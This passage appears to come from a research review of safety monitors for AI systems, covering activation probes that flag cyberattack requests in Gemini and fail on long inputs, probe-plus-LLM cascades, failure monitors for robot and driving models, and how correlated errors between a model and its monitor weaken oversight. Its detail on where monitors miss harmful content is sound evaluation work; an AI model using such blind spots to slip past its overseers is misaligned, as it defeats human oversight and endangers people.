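| Maximum of moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 13.5% |
| Rolling-means attention probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The results follow the pattern of the made-up example. The mean and attention probes raised almost no false alarms on long inputs, but only because they raised almost no alarms at all. (The paper's text says at one point that attention weighting flags too many long inputs, but its results show the opposite.)

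The maximum-based probe with 20 heads caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of harmless long inputs, although its error rates on short inputs had looked normal. Other maximum-based probes did less badly, and the one with the default number of heads flagged 7.8% of harmless long inputs. Maximum-based probes also varied the most between random starting points, and the team could not use the short validation data to pick out the versions that would work on long inputs.

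The rolling-means probe reads the same activations as the mean probe, so Gemini's activations must still have contained signs of the attack. The mean probe failed because averaging diluted those signs.

The rates are less certain than their decimal places suggest. The percentages correspond to 431 short and 231 long attacks, although the paper's list of sample sizes gives 918 and 1,718. The rolling-means probe missed seven of the 231 long attacks, which gives a 95% interval of about 1% to 6% for its miss rate. The attention probe missed 203, so the rolling-means probe clearly did better. The team also picked the rolling-means probe after seeing the test results, which may make its figures look slightly too good.

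The long inputs contain different requests from the short ones, so the drop from 8.6% to 3.0% does not show that attacks are easier to catch in long inputs. Adding text can also never lower a maximum taken over windows, so a probe of this kind should miss fewer attacks and raise more false alarms as inputs get longer.

The weight given to misses also affects the results. The team first set it to 1, and the rolling-means probe then flagged only 0.4% of harmless long inputs but missed 16.7% of short attacks and 10.0% of long ones. The team thought these miss rates were too high and raised the weight to 5. This helped the attention probe little, reducing its miss rate on long attacks only from 92.2% to 87.9%.

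Tests without a distribution shift would not have exposed the attention probe's weakness. The team also trained its designs on public text-classification datasets, using activations from a smaller open model, Gemma 2 9B, with training and test data from the same source. The attention probe had the highest median AUC, 0.983, compared with 0.979 for a rolling-means probe. Someone choosing a design from those results could easily have picked the attention probe, which missed 88% of long attacks.

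Even with the length problem solved, another kind of shift still caused errors. The selected probe missed 26.3% of harmful multi-turn conversations, of which the training data had only 41 examples. This was better than the mean probe's 63.3%, but still about three times the selected probe's miss rate on short attacks.

### Prompted language models on the same inputs

The team also tested three Gemini models as monitors, instructing each to decide whether the text was a request for a cyberattack. These models answer yes or no, so they needed no threshold.

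| Model | Misses, short | Misses, long | Harmless flagged, long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% |

Long inputs can therefore be a problem for language models used as monitors, as well as for probes. Flash-Lite, the smallest of the three, missed about one attack in nine on short inputs and more than half on long ones. Flash and Pro did slightly better on long inputs than on short ones, though this could be because the two sets contain different requests. Pro, though larger than Flash, missed about twice as many attacks but raised fewer false alarms. It flagged 6.7% of harmless short questions about security, compared with 14.1% for Flash.

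The instruction's wording doesn't seem to explain the models' errors. The team tried eight other versions of the instruction on short inputs. Some reduced misses and others reduced false alarms, but none reduced both.

The selected probe compares well with Flash on short attacks, long attacks and harmless security questions, but Flash missed only 13.5% of the conversations with several turns, about half as many as the probe. The paper says that a close variant of the selected probe outperforms all the language models, but its table lists a weighted test error of 2.5% for that variant, 2.2% for Pro and 2.0% for Flash. These weighted figures are also doubtful, because applying the stated weights to the published error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash, so the separate error rates are safer to rely on.

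### Training on long inputs or changing the design

Training on long inputs fixes the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed 9.4% of short attacks and 1.3% of long ones, and flagged 1.2% of harmless long inputs. Attention weighting can therefore work on long documents. The weights are exponential in q·y, so a difference of about 9 gives one token 7,500 times the weight of another. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large difference, since a much smaller one already separates the examples.

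However, training cost 22 times as much. The activations for a full set of million-token inputs don't fit in the training chips' memory, so the team had to build a system that loads them in pieces. The cost matters most to researchers comparing many designs, because they must pay it for each one.

Running an attention probe on long inputs is cheap by comparison. The probe doesn't need to store earlier tokens or revisit them. It keeps the weighted average so far, A, and the total weight so far, Z. When a new token arrives with score v and weight e^s, the probe updates them:

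Z_new = Z + e^s

A_new = A + (e^s / Z_new)(v − A)

The dilution also appears in the second formula, where each new token moves the average less as Z grows, unless its weight grows as well.

A better design avoids most of the training cost. Besides testing the rolling-means probe, the team searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program, building on the best-scoring versions. Starting from the attention probe, AlphaEvolve generated about 2,500 designs and found, by itself, ones that take a maximum over tokens. The final design missed 9.7% of short attacks and 4.8% of long ones, and flagged 1.7% of harmless long inputs.

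As the paper says, this probe's weights were learned only from short inputs, but AlphaEvolve used some long inputs to score the candidate designs. The researchers also knew from the start that length was the problem. Neither result shows that a team could find the right design for a shift it had not anticipated.

### Handing uncertain cases to a language model

Another remedy is a cascade, in which a monitor that needs little compute classifies the clear cases and a prompted language model, which needs more, classifies the rest. Prompts that the first monitor scores at or below a threshold t₁ pass as harmless, those at or above a second threshold t₂ trigger an alarm, and those in between go to the language model.

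To choose the thresholds, the team started from a system that sends every prompt to the language model, then gradually let the probe decide some prompts instead. With the prompts sorted by probe score, the probe can pass the lowest as harmless or flag the highest. Each step extends one of these groups, which saves calls to the language model and changes the error. The two ends don't affect each other, so the method repeatedly takes the step that adds the least error per call saved. Some steps reduce the error, because the probe is sometimes right where the language model is wrong.

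The best cascade of probe and Flash had a lower test error than either alone. The paper gives two figures for the share of prompts this cascade sends to Flash, 8% and about 3%. A cheaper setting on the same curve still beat Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. But the error bars of most settings overlap, and the team drew the curve from the test data, so the improvement in accuracy is less certain than the savings. Flash was also a better second stage than Pro at every cost.

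A cascade can't correct a probe's confident errors, because it sends the language model only the inputs with uncertain probe scores. In the made-up example, the mean probe scores the long document −1.9996 with the passage and −2 without it, so any cascade that passes ordinary long documents as harmless would pass this one too. The first stage therefore has to work on long inputs, at least well enough to give harmful ones uncertain scores.

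Several developers now use this arrangement. The DeepMind team says its findings informed the probes in the public versions of Gemini, and the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* reports that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that start with a probe. Cunningham and colleagues had earlier found that linear probes could perform as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation, and could serve as a first stage. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with activation probes as the first layer and a model-based reviewer as the second. This system monitors the company's own models for misbehaviour in internal use, rather than monitoring for misuse by customers.

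### A probe trained on long conversations

Alfano and colleagues' November 2026 probe also detects cyber misuse, but they trained it on long inputs from the start. The training conversations had a median length of about 19,000 tokens and a maximum of 221,000, still much shorter than the inputs in the DeepMind tests. The probe updates a fixed-size internal state with each token instead of averaging token scores or taking their maximum, so every score can reflect the tokens before it. It reads one layer of Beam, a language model from Reflection AI, and has about 350,000 parameters.

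The team compared the new probe with other designs on the same conversations, using a version of AUC that counts only false-alarm rates below 10% (0.5 is still guessing and 1 is perfect). The new probe scored 0.884 at picking out harmful passages, while an attention probe scored 0.786. The attention probe averaged over everything up to the current token, much like the DeepMind design that failed on long inputs.

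The labels mattered even more than the design. Most earlier studies gave each conversation or turn a single label, while Alfano and colleagues labelled over a million separate passages. In one matched comparison, a probe trained on passage labels scored 0.900 at finding harmful requests, while one trained on conversation labels scored 0.641. The probe trained on conversation labels was slightly better at deciding whether a conversation contained any harm (0.958 against 0.947). Scoring only whole conversations would therefore hide a large difference in how well probes locate the harm.

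All the monitors, including the language models, still got worse at recognizing harmful passages as the text before those passages grew longer, although the new probe performed best at every length. Only 29 conversations in this comparison reached 128,000 tokens. Long conversations also differ from short ones in content, so the decline may not be due to length alone.

The source of the training data made a bigger difference. A probe trained only on synthetic conversations scored 0.937 on new synthetic ones but 0.698 on conversations from real deployments and outside vendors. Training on a mixture of all the sources, with slightly fewer labelled passages in total, raised the second score to 0.836 and lowered the first by only 0.007.

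The probes had seemed much more robust to changes within the synthetic data. The team trained probes on conversations with simulated tools and tested them on ones with real tools, then did the same with different conversation-generating models and different styles of request. In five of the six comparisons, the score changed by 0.012 or less. Performance under shifts that researchers can easily create in their own data may therefore be a poor guide to performance in real use.

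Even the final probe, trained on the full mixture, did worse on real traffic than on synthetic conversations. With the same thresholds, it detected 92.5% of harmful conversations from deployment, compared with 97.8% of synthetic ones, and flagged 6.9% of harmless conversations from deployment, compared with 2.5% of synthetic ones.

### Typos, added instructions and a frozen probe

*Latent Undertow* (2026) found that ordinary typos in short inputs can also disrupt activation probes, even when the monitored model still understands what the user wants. Its tests cover the same ways of combining tokens as the Gemini study. Adding a fixed text after the user's message dilutes the effect of the typos, and the probe can still tell the classes apart. The monitored model can process this text in a separate branch, so the user's conversation doesn't change.

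*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) also adds text after the user's message, an instruction to classify it. This consistently improved the detection of malicious inputs on benchmarks that the probe had not trained on. Even an instruction with no meaningful criterion improved the ranking of inputs, and naming the real criterion helped further at low false-alarm rates. All the inputs were single chat messages, so it is unclear whether the method would help with long documents or agents that use tools.

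*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, September 2026) reports a more encouraging result for probes used without retraining. It tested probes that detect a language model's own mistakes rather than misuse. Each prompt assigned actions to eight things, added some filler, and asked for the action that belonged to one of them. The probe used the activations at the last token to produce its own answer. The monitor's score was the probe's confidence if the two answers matched, and the negative of that confidence if they differed.

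The comparison was with the model's own confidence, measured by how far its top answer was ahead of the second. The researchers trained a probe for each of six models, froze it, and changed one feature of the task at a time:

| Test condition | Average AUC advantage of the frozen probe | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New vocabulary | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
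| New filler text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| New level of interference | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New vocabulary and filler | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| New interference and filler | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

The frozen probes kept most of their advantage under each single shift, averaging 0.100 across the three. With two shifts at once, the probe for one model, OLMoE-1B-7B, did worse than the model's own confidence, by 0.081 and 0.149. That probe also had the smallest advantage before any shift.

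This doesn't contradict the Gemini results. The probe read a single token at the end of the prompt, so it had no long list of scores to average. The AUCs also don't measure how many cases a fixed threshold would miss. The probe could keep its advantage over the model's own confidence while both detectors got worse, and Ravulapalli and colleagues don't report the separate AUCs needed to rule this out.

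## Failure monitors for robots and cars

Activation probes can also monitor models that control machines. A vision-language-action (VLA) model receives camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mushroom on the plate", and outputs movements for a robot arm or a car. Its monitor must raise an alarm before a failure happens, because a later alarm is of little use.

Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe the usual design. A visual encoder, often CLIP or a similar model, turns the images into embeddings. A language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into commands. The first two parts come from pretraining on web images and text. Developers then fine-tune the model on demonstrations by minimizing

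loss = −Σ_t log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t, instruction)

where o_t is what the robot observes at step t, a_t is the demonstrated action, and π is the probability that the model gives to that action. The model learns to copy demonstrations, which seldom show how to recover from a mistake. A small error can therefore lead to camera images unlike any in the training data, and then to more errors. In this way a robot can cause its own distribution shift.

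VLA models also do worse on new tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates of up to 80 or 90% on tasks from their training and 30 to 60% on others.

### Layout, images and wording

In *ForesightSafety-VLA*, Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 66 simulated tabletop scenarios with hazards such as hot cookware or fragile objects. They used ten of them to compare how changes to the layout, the camera image and the instruction affected five models.

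Changes to the layout, such as extra hazards and less clearance, reduced safe task completion the most. Changes to the image, from different lighting to blocked views, also clearly hurt performance, but part of the effect was easy to overlook because robots came closer to hazards before their success rates fell much. Rewording an instruction made little difference, but ambiguous instructions, dangerous requests and injected commands seriously hurt performance.

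The ranking of layout changes against image changes is less certain than the finding that rewording has a mild effect. Lyu and colleagues chose the size of each difficulty step, and there is no common scale for comparing a narrower gap with a darker picture. A tighter layout also makes a task harder for any robot, even one trained on that layout. Image changes don't alter the physical scene, so they are a cleaner test of distribution shift.

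Across all 66 scenarios, OpenVLA-oft, the best of the four models with complete results, finished the task in 48% of episodes and broke a safety limit in one in eight of the finished episodes. ACT, the weakest, finished 32% and broke a limit in three in eight of those. Most monitors learn to predict whether the task will fail, so an episode in which the robot touches a hot pan but still delivers the cup counts as a success in their training.

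### Why monitors use the same model

A separate monitor has to keep up with the robot. Robometer, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters that judges a robot's progress, needs about 550 milliseconds per judgement on the hardware used in one comparison, but some of the robots in these studies receive new commands at least every 400 milliseconds. Another approach is to sample several actions and check whether they agree, but Gu and colleagues found that drawing ten samples made two VLA models 1.5 and 2.2 times slower.

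Detecting unfamiliar inputs takes less compute, but a general-purpose robot often meets unfamiliar tasks that it can do well. A probe on the VLA model's own activations also takes little compute, and those activations may contain information about how the task is going. A monitor could also check the explanations that some driving models write for each planned path.

### A changed explanation as an alarm

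*Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested the explanations that Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, gives for its driving. The model plans a path of 64 points over the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short reason for it, such as slowing down because the car ahead is braking.

The study ran the model on 1,996 driving clips, first with clean images and then with eight disturbances. A change of even one word in the model's explanation counted as an alarm. A shift of more than 5 metres in the planned path, added up over the whole path, counted as an unsafe event.

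| Disturbance | Unsafe events | Caught | False alarms | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise | 18.8% | 78.7% | 4.1% | 0.87 |
| Moderate noise | 48.5% | 60.1% | 11.3% | 0.74 |
| Heavy noise | 61.0% | 62.4% | 18.9% | 0.72 |
| Severe noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.68 |
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.86 |
| Dense fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.75 |
| Darkness | 51.7% | 63.5% | 12.8% | 0.75 |
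| Glare | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 0.81 |

The alarm worked best when the fewest clips were unsafe. Among clips without an alarm, only about 5% were unsafe under mild noise, but about 55% were unsafe under severe noise, so the absence of an alarm was then little evidence of safety. Priyadershi and Frtunikj stress that at least 79% of alarms were correct under every disturbance. Under severe noise, however, raising an alarm on every clip would have been correct 70.6% of the time.

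Their hypothesis is that severe image corruption affects the model's two outputs differently. The language part can fall back on phrases that were common in its training, so it keeps producing fluent text with little basis in the image. The path planner has no such fallback and fails. In support of this, paths under severe noise shifted by 8.6 metres on average even when the explanation stayed the same. The model also wrote phrases like "the lane ahead is clear" with about the same confidence whether the image was clean or corrupted.

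The hypothesis fits the missed events better than the false alarms. When noise went from moderate to severe, the monitor caught a slightly larger share of unsafe events, but false alarms more than doubled. In those extra false alarms, the text changed but the path hardly did, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis describes. Priyadershi and Frtunikj did not test the hypothesis directly, which they could have done by measuring how much each part relies on the image.

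"Unsafe" is also a strong word for what they measured. With d_i as the distance that point i of the path moved, the measure is

√(d_1² + d_2² + … + d_64²)

If every point moves by the same amount, a shift of 0.63 metres each, much less than the width of a lane, is enough to pass the 5-metre mark. The shift is also measured from the model's earlier plan, not from the path the driver took. In darkness, over half the clips passed the mark, but the average error against the driver's path rose only from 2.00 to about 2.05 metres, so many of the "unsafe" plans were probably about as good as the originals.

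This was an offline test on pairs of clean and disturbed images, and a car driving in fog has no clean copy of the image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj don't claim to have a deployable monitor. They suggest comparing explanations from one frame to the next, or training a small classifier on the explanations. Speed would be another obstacle, because the model took 8 to 15 seconds per frame on a data-centre GPU, which is longer than the period each plan covered.

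Cleaning up the images beforehand helped little. The best of six standard filters reduced the movement of the path by an average of 0.7 metres, from roughly 22 metres. The filters seemed to help clips with very large movements and harm those with small ones. Chance alone would produce at least part of that pattern, because extreme cases tend to look less extreme on any second run.

### Signs of failure in the activations

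Gu and colleagues looked at activations instead of text. They plotted the activations of one vision-language-action (VLA) model and found that those from failing episodes gathered in the same region, even across different tasks. They therefore trained one small network on activations from several tasks to produce a failure score, labelling every step of a failed episode as failing.

The simpler version of the monitor had an average AUC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on new ones across four simulated set-ups. Methods that only measure distance from earlier activations declined more on new tasks. On one benchmark, the AUC of a distance method fell from 0.88 to 0.53, while the trained network's fell from 0.90 to 0.85.

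These figures use the highest score from each episode, so an alarm after the failure counts as much as one before it. In two of the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped. Gu and colleagues set the threshold from successful episodes, so it limits false alarms but not missed failures.

### Training on the time before a failure

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, address both problems with a probe called VLA-TuG. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to mark when each failure began in videos of failed episodes. In training, all steps up to that moment are labeled as failing, and later steps are left out. Leaving them out is meant to make the probe learn what comes before a bowl is dropped, rather than what a dropped bowl looks like.

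The main score is the share of failures that the probe flags by the time they begin, averaged over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Alarms unrelated to failures would score about 20% or less.

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (recurrent version), new tasks | Distance method, familiar tasks | Distance method, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | 67.9% | 40.2% | 40.4% | 69.6% | 30.6% |
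| New combinations | 67.0% | 47.0% | 41.2% | 64.4% | 22.3% |
| New skills | 67.8% | 39.0% | 30.1% | 71.2% | 15.9% |
| Real robot | 47.6% | 25.8% | 25.1% | 43.0% | 19.6% |

The distance method was the best of these on familiar tasks in two of the four tests, but it was nearly useless on new skills. VLA-TuG also lost much of its score on new tasks, but it kept more of it than the other methods did where the change was largest. It had a relative lead of 30% on new skills, or about nine points. On the real robot, it was barely ahead of SAFE, and the lead disappeared when Podolinsky and colleagues moved the failure times one second later.

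The labels seem to explain the gain, since the same probe's score on new skills fell from 39.0% to 21.6% when it was given SAFE's labels. However, the new labels mark even the first frame of a failed episode as failing, before the robot has done anything wrong. The probe could therefore partly learn which tasks are difficult, and its alarms on those tasks would count as very early detections. This would help less on new skills, so the scores there, though lower than on familiar tasks, are better evidence that the probe can detect a coming failure.

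### Limits on both kinds of error

An operator of VLA-TuG sets a maximum false-alarm rate and a minimum early-detection rate. A statistical method, Learn-then-Test, then tries 181 thresholds on separate calibration episodes. It accepts a threshold only if one that missed either target would be very unlikely to produce such good results. With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both targets on new episodes of the same kind. If no threshold passes, the method returns none.

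The test is strict enough that, with 80 successful calibration episodes and a false-alarm limit of 20%, a threshold passes only if it raises at most six false alarms, a rate of 7.5%. If the true rate were 20%, the probability of six or fewer false alarms would be 0.18%, which is below the method's cutoff of 0.25%. The probability of seven or fewer would be 0.53%, which is above it. The difference between 7.5% and 20% leaves some room for error if the tasks later change.

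Podolinsky and colleagues tried this in 14 simulated runs and compared it with two other ways of setting a threshold. On familiar tasks, both targets held in every run where the method returned a threshold. The table shows the results on new tasks:

| False-alarm limit | Early-detection target | Runs with a threshold | False-alarm limit held | Detection target held | Limit held, other two methods |
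|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 and 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 and 3 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 and 1 of 14 |
| 50% | 65% | 10 of 14 | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 0 and 0 of 14 |

VLA-TuG reports that its bounds held in up to 86% of runs, against at most 21% for the baselines. The 86% is six of the seven runs in which its method returned a threshold, and it applies only to the false-alarm limit. The other seven runs, presumably the harder ones, are not counted. The 21% also leaves out some better results for the other methods, which stayed within the limit in 29% of runs at one setting and in up to half of them at a 10% limit. At 10%, VLA-TuG's method never returned a threshold. Its advantage on new tasks still looks real, since the other methods almost never stayed within the looser limits, but 14 runs is a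 small sample, and some of them share the same new tasks.

The targets themselves are modest. With a 15% limit on false alarms, the method could promise to catch only 15% of failures in time.

Podolinsky and colleagues also calculate that at least 58 to 71% of alarms would be correct, depending on the targets. These figures depend on how often the robot fails, and theirs failed in 58% of episodes on this benchmark. At that failure rate, with a 20% false-alarm limit and 35% early detection, the guaranteed share of correct alarms is about 71%. For a robot that fails in 5% of episodes, the same formula gives about 8%.

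### Monitoring progress

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes P²*, avoid the need for examples of failure. They train a linear probe on successful demonstrations to estimate what fraction of the task remains, and raise an alarm when the robot falls behind schedule. With r as the probe's estimate, t as the time so far and μ as the average length of a successful demonstration, the score is

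s = r − (1 − t/μ)

If a task normally takes 20 seconds and after 15 seconds the probe estimates that 60% of it remains, the score is 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35.

The progress probe takes 0.026 milliseconds per step, roughly 20,000 times less than Robometer. In simulation, its AUC for whole episodes was 0.91 on familiar tasks and 0.90 on tasks it had not trained on. A detector of unfamiliar activations, also trained only on successes, fell from 0.90 on familiar tasks to 0.63 on new ones. SAFE did slightly better than the probe on familiar tasks (0.93) and about the same on new ones.

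Some of this performance may come from elapsed time alone. After 30 seconds of a 20-second task, the score is 0.5 even if the probe estimates that nothing remains to be done. If failed episodes run until a time limit, as they often do in simulators, a monitor that used only elapsed time would catch many of them. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't report that comparison, but their probe does catch most failures late. With 5% false alarms, it had caught none a quarter of the way through the episodes, 19% halfway through and 64% by the end.

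On a real robot arm, the paper reports that the progress probe has an average AUC of 0.78 over six familiar tasks, the highest of all the monitors tested. But the probe's six scores in the paper's table average only 0.72, while those of the detector of unfamiliar activations average 0.76, not the printed 0.69. It is therefore doubtful that the probe ranks first on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the printed averages are correct, and the probe leads by 0.81 to 0.69.

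Its worst result was 0.26, well below chance, on pouring coffee beans without spilling any. A robot that spills a few beans can keep pouring at the normal pace, so a monitor that tracks progress has little to detect. The exact figure is unreliable because there were only 20 episodes per task.

### Early warnings from OpenVLA

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) tested OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Covering part of the camera image reduced its successes from 57 to 17 out of 100 episodes. A linear probe trained to detect the steps shortly before a failure had an AUC of 0.972 within failed episodes. When the camera image was shifted around instead, the AUC was 0.689 without retraining the probe.

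The test episodes had the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training episodes. The failure times came from a simple set of rules, and nobody checked them. Mahato and Ren conclude that the activations contain information about failures in hindsight, but they don't conclude that the probe can predict failures in new episodes. They also accept that the probe may be detecting how far the task has progressed. That would help a lot in this test, because it compares steps near a failure with earlier steps and puts the failure at the end of the episode if the rules find no specific mistake.

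They then set the threshold so that 5% of steps in undisturbed episodes would exceed it. The probe gave 3.32 separate warnings per undisturbed episode, although warnings were active only 2.6% of the time. As with long documents, a low error rate per step can still produce many errors when there are many steps. Some of those warnings may have been correct, since OpenVLA failed 43 of the 100 undisturbed episodes in the main test.

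### Gaps between pedestrians

A driving model might also miss some pedestrians more often than others. For vision-language models, there is little evidence on gaps by skin tone, age or region. Research on ordinary pedestrian detectors dates back to at least 2019, when Martim Brandao published a study of age and gender bias. More recently, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) analysed fairness in pedestrian detection by pose and by how much of the person is hidden. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) concerns the later decision to give way, where a car could yield less readily to some people even if it detects everyone equally well.

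The monitor studies don't show whether fog or darkness widens a performance gap by age. Priyadershi and Frtunikj group their clips by manoeuvre, not by who is on the road, and the robot studies mostly use objects on a table. A study of this question would have to compare people at similar distances, because a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult.

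## What a monitor's errors do to the system it guards

A shift that raises a monitor's error rates by only a few percentage points can do disproportionate damage. The amount of damage also depends on factors that error rates don't measure, such as how rare harm is and whether the monitor tends to fail on the same inputs as the model it guards.

### Rare harms

Suppose one message in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful messages and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. A million messages then include 100 harmful ones. The monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 9,999 harmless messages, so only 0.9% of its alarms are real. With π as the share of messages that are harmful, d as the detection rate and f as the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real, or precision, is

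precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If a shift triples the false alarm rate to 3%, precision falls to 0.3%. Staff who check every alarm then have about 30,000 to read instead of 10,000, and they find the same 90 cases.

A rise in misses is harder to notice. If detection falls from 90% to 60%, four times as many harmful messages get through (40 per million messages instead of 10), but alarms only drop from 10,089 to 10,059 and accuracy stays at 99.0%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have an accuracy of 99.99%, which is why *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns against judging a safety predictor by accuracy alone.

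One in 10,000 is a realistic figure. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.05% contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Both are rough estimates, because OpenAI's detection system has the same problem with false alarms.

Tests usually contain a far higher share of harmful cases than a monitor meets in deployment. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting unethical actions, calculates precision as if 8% of cases were harmful. At that rate, Qwen3-30B-A3B has a precision of 89% and misses 27% of harmful cases, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%. With the same error rates and one harmful case in 10,000, its precision would be about 0.9%. Small tests can't rule out precision this low. A monitor that raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless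 cases could still have a true false-alarm rate of 0.3%. If it also missed 27% of harmful cases, its precision would be below 3% with one harmful case in 10,000.

AUC doesn't depend on how common harm is, so it doesn't show the drop in precision when harm is rarer. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence with 90% detection and 1% false alarms. Its precision is 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks, but 8.3% when 0.1% are. The paper suggests checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, where attacks are likely to be more common.

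How much harm gets through also depends on how common each kind of harmful request is. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate by the frequency of each type of request in real traffic. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 15.2% of sexual requests and 2.2% of requests about self-harm. Sexual requests were also over 100 times as common in a collection of real conversations, so their expected number of failures per query is about 800 times as high. The paper gives a smaller product for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its formula. The calculation also leaves out severity, and one failure on self-harm may do more damage than many failures on sexual requests.

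Another way to raise precision is to send the first monitor's alarms to a second one, much as the Gemini cascade passes on uncertain cases. If the second monitor had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, it would confirm 81 of the 90 real alarms and only 100 of the 9,999 false ones, for a precision of 45%. But the same harmless messages may trigger false alarms in both monitors. If the second one confirmed 20% of the false alarms, precision would be 4%.

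### When the model and its monitor fail together

The same problem affects misses. Let p be the probability that a model fails, for instance by helping with a harmful request, and q the probability that its monitor fails to flag the case. Then

P(both fail) = pq + r√(p(1−p)q(1−q))

where r is the correlation between the two failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula for pairs of language models. It follows from the definition of correlation. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a success, the covariance of the two is P(both fail) − pq, and r is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations, √(p(1−p)) and √(q(1−q)).

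With p = q = 0.1, the model and the monitor fail together on 1% of test cases if their failures are independent, and on 5.5% if r = 0.5. With r = 0.5, the monitor misses 55% of the model's failures, although its miss rate over all test cases is only 10%.

A shift can create this correlation by itself. Suppose the model and the monitor each fail on 5% of familiar inputs and 55% of unfamiliar ones, and that within each kind of input their failures are independent:

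| Share of unfamiliar inputs | Each fails | Both fail, if independent overall | Both actually fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 30% | 9% | 15.3% |

In the first row, r is 0.25 only because the same inputs are difficult for both systems. When unfamiliar inputs become more common, each system fails three times as often, but both fail together nearly five times as often.

If a model and its monitor share a base model or training data, the same inputs are likely to be out of distribution for both. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard started as general language models, and an activation probe has only the monitored model's activations to work from. Gaps in pretraining therefore carry over to the monitor. Models from different companies are also trained on much of the same web text, so they may all perform poorly in a language that is scarce online.

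### How often language models make the same errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

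On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Some pairs with no known connection also agreed often. For example, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

These figures can't be used as r in the formula, because they count only questions that both models got wrong. An attractive wrong option could also produce high agreement between otherwise different models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found such an effect, with models that answered incorrectly choosing the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

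Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation directly. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, on 1,000 items that each had labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. To express this as a number of independent votes, Kohli used

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With k = 9 models, this gives about 2.2, and adding more similar models could never raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time. Some of these "errors" may be defensible answers, since people often disagreed on the items too, but that wouldn't make the models' votes any more independent.

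### Shared errors and capability

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more on their wrong answers, even after accounting for company and architecture. On Helm, when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the pair's agreement on wrong answers was about 5 points higher.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. For each question, they multiplied the probabilities that two models gave to each option and added up the products. Averaged over the questions, this sum is how often the models would be expected to agree if they sampled their answers from those probabilities. To get a similarity score, they corrected the average, as Cohen's kappa does, for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy.

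Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both benchmarks. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, which gives little support to the explanation that better models are more similar because they have only the hardest questions left to get wrong.

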